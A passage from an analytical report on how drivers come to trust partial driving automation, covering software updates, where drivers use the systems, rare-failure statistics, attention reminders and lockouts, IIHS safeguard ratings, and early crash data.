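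Nobody appears to have published trust ratings from before and after any of these releases, so we don't know whether owners trusted the new versions more or less than the old ones.

### Too little time to judge each version

Owners can't easily tell for themselves whether a new version is better. Electrek expected version 14 to go at best two to three times as far between critical disengagements, or up to 1,200 miles, which implies 400 to 600 miles for the old version. Suppose the true figures are 400 miles before the update and 1,200 after it, and our commuter counts only her 26 highway miles per trip. With the old version, she would have about a 5% chance of driving 1,200 miles without a critical disengagement, so doing it after the update would be decent evidence of improvement. Driving that far would take her 46 trips, or almost five weeks. But even if the new version is three times better,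 she has only a 37% chance of driving those miles without a critical disengagement.

Tesla went from version 14.3.7 to 14.3.13 in about eight weeks. If it released every version in between, a new one came out roughly every ten days. At that pace, the commuter has to judge several versions together, which is reasonable only if they differ only slightly.

### Separating experience from new software

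Researchers have the same difficulty. Safe Home Alabama's *How drivers adapt to partial automation safeguards over time* summarizes a study of 14 people new to partial automation who used Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3 for a month. If an update had relaxed the warnings halfway through such a study, the drivers would have received fewer warnings without changing their behavior, and it would have looked as if they had adapted. The Volvo trials had a related problem because dealers had updated the software in group C's cars. Some of the rise in trust that the owners in Dikmen's study remembered may also have come from better software.

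An analyst can add the update to the growth model described earlier:

rating = intercept + slope × week + update effect × (1 with the new version, 0 without it) + driver's own differences + error

This doesn't solve the problem if all drivers start in the same week and get the update in week 4. The model's estimate then depends on the assumption that trust would otherwise have followed a straight line, which it didn't in the government study. A jump after week 4 could be due to the update or to ordinary learning.

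A staggered rollout would separate the effect of an update from the effect of experience. Suppose a carmaker picks half of 200 new owners at random to get an update in week 4 and gives it to the rest in week 8. Between weeks 3 and 7, average trust rises from 5.0 to 5.5 in the updated group and from 5.0 to 5.2 in the waiting group. Both groups have gained four weeks of experience, so experience accounts for 0.2 points of the rise and the update for the other 0.3. The researchers would also need logs of when drivers used the system, and separate trust ratings for steering and speed control. Including people who had owned their cars for a year would show whether long experience makes drivers slower to revise their trust.

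The same trial could also test whether explaining an update helps drivers adjust their trust. The LSE researchers who studied Tesla forums advised carmakers to tell users clearly what an update changes and what it means for them. The trial could give half of the drivers such an explanation and the other half the usual release notes, then compare how well each group's trust matches what the new version can do.

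Ordinary rollouts are a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. Version 14 went first to cars with the newest computer, and their owners may differ from people with older cars. Tesla has the logs, but its safety submission to European regulators, *Article 39*, groups driving by quarter, so the figures for the last quarter of 2025 include both version 14 and version 14.2.1. Tesla acknowledges that its comparisons are observational and don't fully account for when drivers choose to use the system.

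A randomized trial would suit changes to controls, driving style or displays better than urgent safety fixes, which a carmaker couldn't reasonably withhold from half its customers. Drivers still waiting for the new version would also hear about it, since about three quarters of the owners in Dikmen's study read forums to learn about updates. A month of reading other people's praise or complaints could change the waiting drivers' trust before the software reached their cars.

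## Whether reliance matches what the system can do

Suppose our commuter switches the automation on for the highway, takes over in the construction zone, and never uses it on city streets. Her reliance roughly matches what the car can do, even if she couldn't explain why. Recordings suggest that many drivers choose where to use automation this way. But they have little chance to learn about failures that happen once in thousands of miles, because most will drive for weeks or months without seeing one.

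### Resolution and specificity

A driver's trust can be right on average but too low in some places and too high in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car gets through the long bend without help 99 times in 100 and through the construction zone 60 times in 100. The commuter expects it to manage about 80 times in 100 in both places. Her average is about right, but she trusts the car too little on the bend and too much in the construction zone. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution, because it doesn't change with the car's performance. If she expected 95 and 65 instead, her resolution would be fairly good, because her trust would differ by 30 points between the two places and the car's performance differs by 39.

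Lee and See distinguish functional specificity (trusting the speed control more than the steering, for example) from temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A driver with high temporal specificity trusts lane centering less as soon as spray hides the lane lines, and more once the road dries. If her temporal specificity were low, her trust might fall only after a winter of trouble.

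Drivers can adjust their trust from one drive to another, at least in a simulator. Ebinger and colleagues found that people using Level 3 automation trusted it less, took over more often and monitored it more on a high-risk drive than on a low-risk one. The researchers introduced automation failures only on a later drive, so these drivers were responding to danger, not to a worse system. That is sensible, since a mistake can do more harm when the risk is high, but it doesn't show that they had noticed what the system can and can't do.

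In studies on real roads, researchers mostly compare where drivers use the automation with how well it works there, although use is an imperfect measure of trust.

### Where drivers switch it on

The most detailed record of the roads and speeds at which drivers use automation comes from a Dutch study, *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022). Its ten participants, three in Teslas and seven in BMWs, were new to Level 2 automation. They drove for about a month without it, then for about two months using it as they liked.

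On highways, the Tesla drivers had steering and speed control on together 63% of the time, and the BMW drivers 57%. On roads with speed limits below 70 km/h (43 mph), they had both on less than 8% of the time. Drivers also preferred to handle the links between highways themselves.

On the highway, drivers used the two functions together least in moving congestion, at 30 to 80 km/h, and more in stop-and-go traffic and at full highway speed. They seem to have switched the automation on for long jams but not for brief slowdowns.

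The BMW can steer automatically with its speed control off, and drivers often used it that way in moving congestion. Stapel and colleagues suggest that drivers trusted the steering in dense traffic but not the speed control. That would be a good example of functional specificity, and the opposite of other studies, where drivers' overall ratings favored speed control over steering. The pattern could also be a side effect of braking, if pressing the pedal canceled the speed control and left the steering on.

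Drivers turned their heads from side to side more when they chose to drive manually than they had in the first month, when they had no automation. That would make sense if they kept the harder parts of the drive, such as lane changes, for themselves. With both automated functions on, they moved their heads about as much as in the first month, but the researchers couldn't tell where they were looking.

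Use showed no consistent trend over 12 weeks. The BMW drivers used the two functions together 9.5 percentage points less in weeks 7 to 9 than in the first three weeks, but the Tesla drivers showed no significant change. If these drivers worked out when to use the automation, they seem to have done most of that within three weeks. Stapel and colleagues warn against generalizing from ten people, and the eight whose details they had were all men who drove at least 30,000 km a year.

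Cooper and colleagues found that the Utah novices also used the automation less in demanding conditions. But many of the Autopilot users in the IIHS survey were comfortable letting the car drive itself on low-speed local roads.

### How often the systems need help

The best independent measurements of system performance come from heavy traffic. In 2025, engineers from AAA, the American motoring organization, drove five cars with partial automation on limited-access highways at busy times. "Notable events", which AAA Mountain West Group (2025) defines as situations the system failed to handle, occurred every 3.2 miles on average. The engineers had to intervene every 3.8 miles, according to CollisionWeek's *Drivers Must Intervene with Traffic Assistance Systems Every 10 Minutes* (2025).

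Of the 533 events in AAA's fact sheet *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), 199 involved a poor response to another vehicle cutting in, and the engineers intervened in 90% of those. Another 151 involved poor lane centering, and the engineers intervened in 73%. In 71, the car didn't start moving again after a stop, which is irritating but rarely dangerous.

Hands-free systems did better. AAA (2025) reports an event every 7.2 miles for these, compared with every 2.3 miles for systems that require hands on the wheel. But the hands-free systems also prompted drivers to put their hands back on the wheel every 5.5 miles, so a driver in heavy traffic wouldn't have her hands off for long.

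The 3.2 miles between events took about nine minutes, an average of 21 mph (34 km/h). This is within the range of speeds at which the Dutch drivers used the automation least, although that average can include a lot of time standing still. Responding to a cut-in also depends mostly on the speed control. If the BMWs had the same weakness, their drivers had a good reason to turn the speed control off in dense traffic and leave the steering on.

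In an earlier test covering about 4,000 miles, AAA (2020) recorded an event about every eight miles, and 73% of the events involved lane keeping. The later test was deliberately done in heavy traffic, so comparing the two doesn't show that the systems got worse. In both tests, engineers were looking for faults and would have noted some that an ordinary driver ignores.

### Handing over and taking back

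Drivers turn partial automation on and off even while they stay on the same road. People with Super Cruise transferred control about ten times per drive, according to *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021). Gershon and colleagues at MIT had expected them to switch it on when they joined the highway and off when they left. If the figure counts transfers in both directions, a typical driver handed over control and took it back about five times per drive.

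Drivers took over to carry out a maneuver themselves or because they felt like driving for a while, not because of danger. Gershon described this as "a high degree of collaboration between the driver and the system". Taking over is therefore often not a sign of distrust. A driver's total miles with the system on are also a poor measure of her judgment, since two people with the same total could have taken over at quite different moments.

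In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) used MIT's recordings of 16 men, eight with Super Cruise and eight with Autopilot, to group 214 Super Cruise takeovers and 525 Autopilot takeovers by what the car did in the next ten seconds. In about two thirds of the Super Cruise cases and 62% of the Autopilot cases, the car carried on at highway speed with little change. The next largest group involved clear braking, often with an exit or slow traffic coming up. When an exit followed a Super Cruise takeover within a minute, it came about 15 seconds later on average if the driver had braked, and about 30 seconds later if the car had carried on with little change. This pattern suggests that the drivers were planning ahead.

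It is harder to tell whether drivers distrust the car's steering on curves. Roughly half of the Super Cruise takeovers and six in ten of the Autopilot takeovers came after a curve, which Yang and colleagues defined as any ten seconds in which the steering wheel stayed turned to one side. They give no figure for how often this happens when drivers leave the automation on. If it happens about as often then, curves had little to do with the decision to take over.

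Of the Super Cruise takeovers, 99.3% happened on freeways or other highways, but this isn't evidence about the drivers' judgment because the system works only on mapped roads. Drivers could use Autopilot on more kinds of roads, and 92% of their takeovers were on freeways or other highways. But the researchers' "highway" category includes secondary highways, which can have traffic lights and cross traffic.

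Together with findings from earlier sections, these studies allow a rough comparison of performance and use:

| Setting | How the systems perform | What drivers do |
|---|---|---|
| Open highway | Best; most systems are meant for it | Have the automation on more than half the time |
| Slow but moving traffic | Testers intervened every 3.8 miles | Use it less than elsewhere on the highway |
| City streets | Most systems are not meant for them; Full Self-Driving is | Rarely use it (under 8% of the time in the Dutch study) |
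| Curves | Some cars stray from the lane | Often take over after one, but perhaps no more than by chance |
| Rain | Heavy rain can stop the lane camera from working | Use it less, though some leave it on |
| Construction | Lane lines may be worn or missing | Use it less; some take over in advance |

In most of these settings, drivers use the system less where it performs worse. We can't say whether they cut back enough, because the performance and usage figures come from different cars and years. The usage figures also don't show how closely drivers were watching the road.

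### What drivers believe about roads they haven't tried

Drivers can use automation in sensible places without understanding it well. For *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people in Iowa who had commuted in a Tesla Model S from Monday to Friday. All of them already had cars with adaptive cruise control. They had two training sessions and were told to use Autopilot only on the divided highway between Cedar Rapids and Iowa City.

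The researchers then asked the drivers what the car would do in various situations, most of which they had never experienced in it. Eight of the nine said that drivers shouldn't use the automation on icy roads. The ninth thought the car could probably detect ice and turn off the automated steering by itself.

They did much worse on city driving. Only two knew that the car would not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Four thought it would handle all of them, two didn't know, and one thought it would handle roundabouts and red lights but not intersections. A week of good experience on the highway had taught them nothing about city streets, and several seem to have guessed optimistically. The Dutch road authority employees described earlier were more cautious about a situation they hadn't met, a deer on the highway, but they'd had an expert beside them explaining the system.

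These mistakes may not lead to misuse. Only one of the nine explicitly said that drivers could use Autopilot in the city, and the study didn't test whether any of them would use it there. The right answers also depend on the car. A driver who correctly learned that this Model S doesn't respond to red lights would be wrong to assume the same of a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Longer experience doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) surveyed 287 users of driver assistance in China. They sorted respondents into four groups by knowledge, and only 27 people (9%) had a relatively strong understanding of adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Respondents' understanding helped predict how much they trusted the technology, as did their age, personality and car brand.

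Huang and colleagues also review earlier surveys. In one, by DeGuzman and Donmez, 47% of owners had false beliefs about ACC, such as thinking it would have no trouble with a stationary vehicle ahead. In another, by Dickie and Boyle, drivers who didn't know the limits of ACC were more willing to use it beyond those limits.

The stationary vehicle is the most worrying of these examples. A driver who uses the automation only on the highway will rarely encounter a red light with it on, but she may come upon a stopped truck there, where she has learned to trust the car most.

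### Knowing the limits and relying too much anyway

Some drivers understand the system's limits. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed 103 Tesla users, of whom 79% knew that Autopilot does not make the car autonomous and 90% knew that they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Yet 75% agreed that Autopilot had no safety issues.

In Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's paper, several drivers described relying on Autopilot more than they should. One had written an entire email while driving a Model X, with no camera monitoring the driver, and said the cabin camera in a Model 3 made this impossible. Another felt safe looking away from the road for a couple of minutes. A third used both hands to open a packet of antacids. The driver quoted in the paper's title admitted to over-trusting Autopilot and using it "too liberally". The researchers conclude that understanding the system correctly did not guarantee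 that people used it properly.

A driver who says she trusts the system too much may have well-calibrated trust but rely on the system more than that trust justifies, perhaps out of habit. If she really believed she trusted it too much, she would presumably trust it less. Better information might help the Iowa drivers who thought the car would stop at red lights, but it would do little for someone who already knows the risk and writes emails while driving anyway.

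As a group, these users clearly distinguished between functions, since far more of them trusted Autopilot than FSD Beta. They showed less sign of distinguishing a system that rarely fails on the highway from one that never does. One said Autopilot's consistency had built a high level of trust over time, "rightly or wrongly". The researchers chose such remarks to illustrate their categories and don't report how many people behaved this way.

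Overreliance can be fatal even on roads suited to the system. Ford limits BlueCruise's hands-free driving to highways the company has mapped. Yet Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to two fatal crashes.

### What a clean record can show

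How much can a driver learn from a system that hasn't failed yet? Assume that failures strike at random and are equally likely on every mile. Then the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no failure = e^(−miles driven ÷ average miles between failures)

The chance of seeing no failures falls to about 5% when a driver has covered three times the average distance between failures. A driver who has seen none can therefore divide her miles by three to find the shortest average distance between failures that is still plausible at 95% confidence.

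Suppose our commuter has driven 870 miles with the automation on and nothing has gone wrong. At 26 highway miles per trip, that takes her a little over three weeks. She can rule out failure rates above about one per 290 miles, but nothing lower. If the true rate is one per 5,000 miles, 84% of drivers with her mileage will have seen no failure at all. A full year of commuting, or 12,480 miles, helps with some rates more than others:

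| Average distance between failures | Chance of none in 870 miles | Chance of none in a year | Clean miles needed to rule out a rate this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 miles | 5% | Practically zero | 870 |
| 5,000 miles | 84% | 8% | 15,000 |
| 100,000 miles | 99% | 88% | 300,000 |

A driver would have to commute for 24 years without a failure, in the same car with the same software, to show that it fails less than once per 100,000 miles. But at the rate AAA found in heavy traffic, she would experience about eight events on a single 26-mile trip. This difference could explain why drivers can tell which roads suit the system but still over-trust it on the best ones. They see plenty of problems within days on a bad road, but driving on a good road gives them almost no evidence about rare, potentially fatal failures.

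The problem gets worse as the commuter sorts roads into finer categories, because she has less evidence about each one. If 2% of her 870 miles were in rain, she has only about 17 wet miles to judge from, and driving those without a failure rules out only rates above one failure per six miles.

Drivers do have other evidence. If a car brakes late for slow traffic, its driver has some reason to worry about a stopped truck. She can also read the manual or hear about other people's crashes. Stapel and colleagues cite research by Larsson in which ACC users kept refining their knowledge of its limits for ten months. But minor faults don't always point to major ones. For example, perfect lane centering doesn't show how a car will respond to a truck parked across the lane.

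Carmakers can learn much more than drivers can about rare failures. If Super Cruise failed once per 100,000 miles, the billion hands-free miles that GM reports would have included about 10,000 failures, while most drivers would have gone a year without one. GM could tell its customers how often the system failed and in what conditions.

The same kind of records could show how well drivers distinguish roads the system can handle from roads it can't. Researchers would need to follow owners for at least a year and log, for each road and condition, how often drivers had to intervene, how often they used the system and how long they looked away. They would also have to review video to identify which interventions were necessary, because cautious drivers intervene even when the car would have coped. If drivers match their reliance to what the system can do, they should use it less or watch it more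 closely where it needs more help.

Studying how drivers respond to rare failures would require a staged test. Researchers could bring in owners after one month, six months or a year of trouble-free driving, put them on a closed track, and have the car fail to slow for a dummy vehicle. They could tell half of each group beforehand how often the system fails across all cars. If trouble-free driving makes drivers overconfident, the owners with the longest trouble-free periods should react latest, and knowing the real failure rate should narrow the gap between groups. Each owner could take the test only once, because the failure would not surprise them a second time.

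## Whether attention reminders and driver monitoring keep drivers watching

Most drivers won't learn about rare failures from their own trips, so carmakers don't rely on experience to keep them watching. The car monitors the driver and issues an attention reminder if she seems inattentive. Reminders clearly change what drivers do. In the most detailed study of drivers' responses over time, people learned within weeks to stop a reminder before it grew stronger. But they also had their hands off the wheel much more often when a reminder began, so it is less clear whether reminders kept them watching the road.

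### A month of reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) analyzed MIT's recordings of the 14 Autopilot novices mentioned earlier. After 90 minutes of training, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. At that rate, our commuter would get about eight alerts on each highway stretch.

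Autopilot judged attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. The cars had cabin cameras, but Autopilot didn't yet use them to monitor drivers. If the car detected too little force, it started a sequence of up to four stages:

| Stage | On the screen | Sound | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small gray icon of hands on a wheel, a message to turn the wheel slightly, flashing blue light | None | Kept driving |
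| 2 | The hands turned red and the light flashed faster | One short tone | Kept driving |
| 3 | Red hands, with the light flashing faster still | Two short tones | Kept driving |
| 4 | Large red hands and a message that automatic steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slowed down and locked the driver out |

About 98% of the alerts stopped at the first stage, usually because the driver nudged the wheel. These drivers responded before the car made any sound, so they must have noticed the screen or expected the alert. The other 72 alerts escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

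Drivers' responses changed over the month:

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that stopped at stage 1, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a stage 1 alert | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| At least one hand on the wheel when the alert began | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

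At these rates, our commuter would get about nine first-stage alerts per trip instead of about seven, but her escalated alerts would drop from about one a week to one every two and a half weeks.

The number of alerts varied widely between drivers, with an average of 276 and a standard deviation of 381. The researchers modeled a separate starting rate for each driver but the same trend for everyone. A few drivers with very many alerts could account for much of the rise, so the result is less certain than its small p-value suggests.

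Software updates probably don't explain the trend. The cars ran 12 software versions during the study, but these dated from 2021 to 2022 and each person drove for only a month, so an update is unlikely to have reached everyone in the same week.

### Obeying sooner or timing it better

The results fit two explanations. Drivers may have learned to obey the reminders sooner, which would explain why fewer alerts escalated. Or they may have learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened, and used that time for other things. Mueller and colleagues favor a combination of both. They cite earlier work by Atwood, Guo and Blanco in which people developed a sense of when reminders would come after fairly brief exposure to them.

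The hand data mostly support the timing explanation. Drivers who had let go of the wheel took as long to put a hand back in week 4 as in week 1, but they let go again about a second sooner once an alert ended. In the periods around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on non-driving tasks rose by 9 points.

A rough calculation suggests that the overall rise in alerts understates the change. Alerts that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 per 1,000 miles in week 1 (about 20% of all alerts) to about 189 in week 4 (57%). Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. Drivers seem to have become better at satisfying the sensor while holding the wheel, and much more willing to let go of it.

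The data on where drivers looked are less worrying. Around first-stage alerts, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking at things such as a phone or the back seat in week 4 than in week 1, but 8 points less looking at the car's screen, so the time they spent watching the road probably changed very little. They may have looked at the phone instead of the screen, though some of those glances at the screen would have been to check on the automation.

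The reminders did little to return drivers' eyes to the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage alert and 74% of the time afterward. During the alert, the figure fell to 56% because the alert drew their eyes to the screen. Drivers spent 26% of their time on non-driving tasks before the alert and 23% after it, so a driver could respond correctly and then go straight back to a task such as eating.

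Escalated alerts may also have dropped because drivers learned that wheel sensors can miss a resting hand. In about two thirds of the escalated alerts with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the alert began. Some novices may have let early alerts escalate because they thought they were already following the instruction. Distraction probably also contributed to the escalations, since drivers spent about half of the time before these alerts on non-driving tasks.

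Mueller and colleagues examined only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one, so the study doesn't show how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. No one drove without reminders, so it also doesn't show whether drivers would have become far more inattentive without them or behaved much the same.

It is also hard to say whether the change made driving safer. IIHS notes that longer lapses of attention carry a greater crash risk, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could help. But if the short lapses are too frequent, the moments of attention between them may be too brief to be useful.

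### The drivers who were locked out

Only four of the 14 drivers reached a lockout. One had 12, another had two, and the other two had one each. Nine of the 16 lockouts came in the first week and one in the fourth.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out are effective deterrents, but the evidence is thin. Excluding the driver who had 12 lockouts leaves only four lockouts, too few to show a trend. The first several lockouts evidently didn't deter that driver. The week-long lockout from Tesla's 2023 recall might work better on such a person, who would have reached the limit well before a twelfth offense.

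Some drivers didn't seem to understand the penalty. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds. They may have missed the message or not known what it meant. A driver is unlikely to learn much from a penalty if she thinks the system has malfunctioned.

The sensor may also have contributed to some of the lockouts. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first alert began. The researchers could see where the driver was looking in only five of the 16 lockouts, so we can't tell how many of these drivers had stopped watching the road.

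### From the steering wheel to the camera

Drivers can stop a wheel sensor's alerts by moving the wheel without watching the road. IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to nudge the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that. If a camera tracks gaze instead, even drivers who only want to silence the alert have to look at the road. The finding that reminders barely returned drivers' eyes to the road may therefore not apply to good camera monitoring.

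The finding about timing is more likely to apply, because drivers can learn how long any system waits before warning them, whether it monitors hands or eyes. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation might help. But with the wheel sensor in their study, about half of the first-stage alerts came while the driver had a hand on the wheel. Faster escalation would turn more of those into loud false alarms, which could lead people to stop using the automation. Drivers would tolerate strict timing more easily if the sensor were more accurate.

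Cameras also have limits. In about a third of the first-stage alerts, trained annotators couldn't reliably code where the driver was looking from video of the driver's face, often because it was dark. A car's camera may do better with infrared light, but no camera can show whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the two fatal BlueCruise crashes mentioned earlier and found that Ford's camera system did not effectively limit visual distraction (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). It recommended that Ford design the system to recognize short distractions that add up over a longer period. The crashes show that a camera doesn't guarantee that drivers watch the road, though two cases can't establish how well the monitoring works for other drivers.

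Researchers could compare wheel-based and gaze-based reminders by lending new users the same car model and randomly assigning half of them to each kind. A separate camera would record where every driver looked throughout each trip. If gaze-based reminders work better, drivers who get them should watch the road more than the other group in the third month as well as the first.

### How IIHS rates the safeguards

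IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covered 14 systems. One earned an acceptable rating, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The table shows eight of them, using the detailed scores in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Shared steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
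| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Good |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
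| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Good |

To earn a good score on reminders, a car must combine two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds of the driver's attention lapsing. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind or start slowing down. Lexus Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven of the 14 systems didn't combine two kinds of alert even in the first 15 seconds. The Autopilot in the Mueller study would also have had trouble with this test, because its silent first stage could last about 15 seconds.

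If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. Only GM's system did all three.

The overall IIHS ratings don't rank systems by how well they keep drivers watching, because they also count other safeguards. BlueCruise scored as well as any system on monitoring and reminders but was rated poor overall, partly because drivers could use it with automatic emergency braking turned off. IIHS also tests how a car responds when someone deliberately acts inattentive, and nobody has shown that owners of the better-rated cars watch the road more.

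The 2024 IIHS ratings are also getting old. IIHS tested Tesla software from before the 2023 recall and said it expected carmakers to improve quickly. It does not appear to have published a second round, so the scores may be too low for cars that have since improved.

### Letting the driver steer

Automakers can also try to keep drivers involved without alerts by letting them adjust the steering while the automation stays on. IIHS tested this idea in the study mentioned earlier, an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used Ford, GM, Nissan or Tesla systems. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do in each situation.

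On a clear, empty road, Ford, Nissan, GM and Tesla owners gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel. Their answers differed when the car had to pass a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Ford and Nissan owners, whose systems allow shared steering, were 40% less likely than GM and Tesla owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely if the pickup had been weaving, according to IIHS. Both figures are relative differences, not percentage points.

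Each group included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that requires hands on the wheel, so differences in hands-on rules alone can't explain the gap. The similar answers about the empty road also suggest that GM and Tesla owners weren't simply more inclined to let go of the wheel everywhere.

Buyers of these makes still differ in other ways, and people may not do what they say they would. The proposed explanation is that drivers dislike having to reactivate a system after steering, but most owners believed their system stayed on when they steered, even when it didn't. Mueller suggests that the design influences drivers whether or not they understand it, which is possible because habits can form without much thought. A survey can't confirm this, but recordings of the same drivers in both kinds of car could.

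### What drivers think of being monitored

Mueller and colleagues report from their earlier survey work that regular users find attention reminders only mildly annoying, but lockouts and other emergency measures far more unpleasant. If so, carmakers can use ordinary reminders without losing many users, and the prospect of a lockout gives drivers a reason to respond. But many owners misunderstand lockouts, including some whose own cars have them.

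People also accept the idea of monitoring before they have used it. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports that in a national survey of more than 1,000 drivers, a majority said they would be comfortable with sensors on the steering wheel, a camera monitoring their hands, or a camera tracking where they look. Those most comfortable with monitoring tended to say it would make them feel safer.

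People who preferred hands-free lane centering were the most accepting of monitoring, but some of them said the feature would give them more opportunity to do other things while driving. Being comfortable with monitoring therefore isn't a sign that someone will supervise the car well.

### Who should set the rules

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring, so each carmaker decides how long a driver may look away and what happens next. In March 2026, the NTSB said a standard was urgently needed and recommended that NHTSA require all new cars with partial automation to have monitoring that can minimize inattention, complacency and misuse. It noted that IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, already use stricter tests.

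The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it can't make rules. NHTSA replied that it would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise pending, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and noted that alcohol had impaired one of the two drivers.

Another law could indirectly bring more monitoring into cars. Congress has ordered that new cars detect impaired drivers, but NHTSA has missed its deadline for the rule. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that the agency told Congress in February that the technology wasn't ready. IIHS plans to require features that detect signs of impairment for its top safety award, which could bring results sooner than a federal rule because carmakers value the award. However, a system built to recognize drunkenness won't necessarily notice a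 sober driver reading a message.

In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary about an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards in conditions that interfere with the cabin camera, and what evidence would lead the agency to treat the monitoring as a safety defect. He requested an answer by September 30.

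Videos of drivers asleep in Teslas can't show how often this happens. People film and post what is shocking, some clips could be staged, and with millions of Teslas on the road, even a rare event could be filmed several times. The videos are better evidence that the safeguards sometimes fail, because a car that monitors its driver well should respond long before a passing motorist has time to film the driver asleep.

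Krishnamoorthi also objected to messages that Tesla reportedly began showing in 2025. One read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). He argued that the message encourages drivers to use a system that needs constant supervision just when the car has detected signs that they are less able to supervise it.

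The message could help a tired driver who would keep going whatever the car told her, since automatic steering could keep her from drifting out of her lane. But the automation may also make her drowsier, and the message implies that it will help her focus. Tesla could test this by showing some drowsy drivers that message and others a suggestion to stop and rest, then comparing how many pulled over and how alert those who kept driving remained.

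## Whether inattention under automation shows up in crashes

If drivers watch the road less as their trust grows, some will eventually miss a hazard that the car also misses, and crash. Such crashes should be rare if drivers instead adapt and stay vigilant. Crash records don't yet show which of these is happening. Inattentive drivers have had serious crashes with the automation on, but nobody has shown that the automation makes crashes more common overall, or that the risk grows with months of use.

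### Why crash records are hard to interpret

Serious crashes are rare. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving on, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. At that rate, our commuter would have one on her highway stretch about every 425 years. The government study of 120 borrowers had too few events, even counting near-crashes, to tell whether automation made a difference.

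Drivers also use automation mostly on safer roads. Interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes (Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*), so their crash rate per mile was about a third of the rate on other roads. A driver who always used automation on interstates and never elsewhere would seem about three times as safe with it on, even if the automation had no effect.

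A third difficulty is that the crash rate depends on the system as well as the driver. Suppose, hypothetically, that a car needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles, and she fails to do so one time in 100. She would crash once per million miles. After an update, the car needs her only once every 40,000 miles, but she has become less attentive and fails one time in 50. She now crashes once per two million miles, half as often as before, even though she is twice as likely to miss a hazard.

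### Cars with and without lane centering

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, uses insurance claims to compare cars of the same model with different equipment. HLDI (2019) reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but its 2021 update did not confirm this. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding ACC or ProPILOT did not reduce claims further.

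BMWs with the same warning and braking features had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had ACC had 25% fewer. Lane centering brought no significant further reduction. It is unclear how much of the additional reduction came from ACC, because BMWs with ACC also had more capable emergency braking.

Insurance claims include many parking-lot scrapes, which partial automation couldn't prevent. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures. The table compares cars with partial automation to cars with only the matching crash-avoidance features. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes per mile, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

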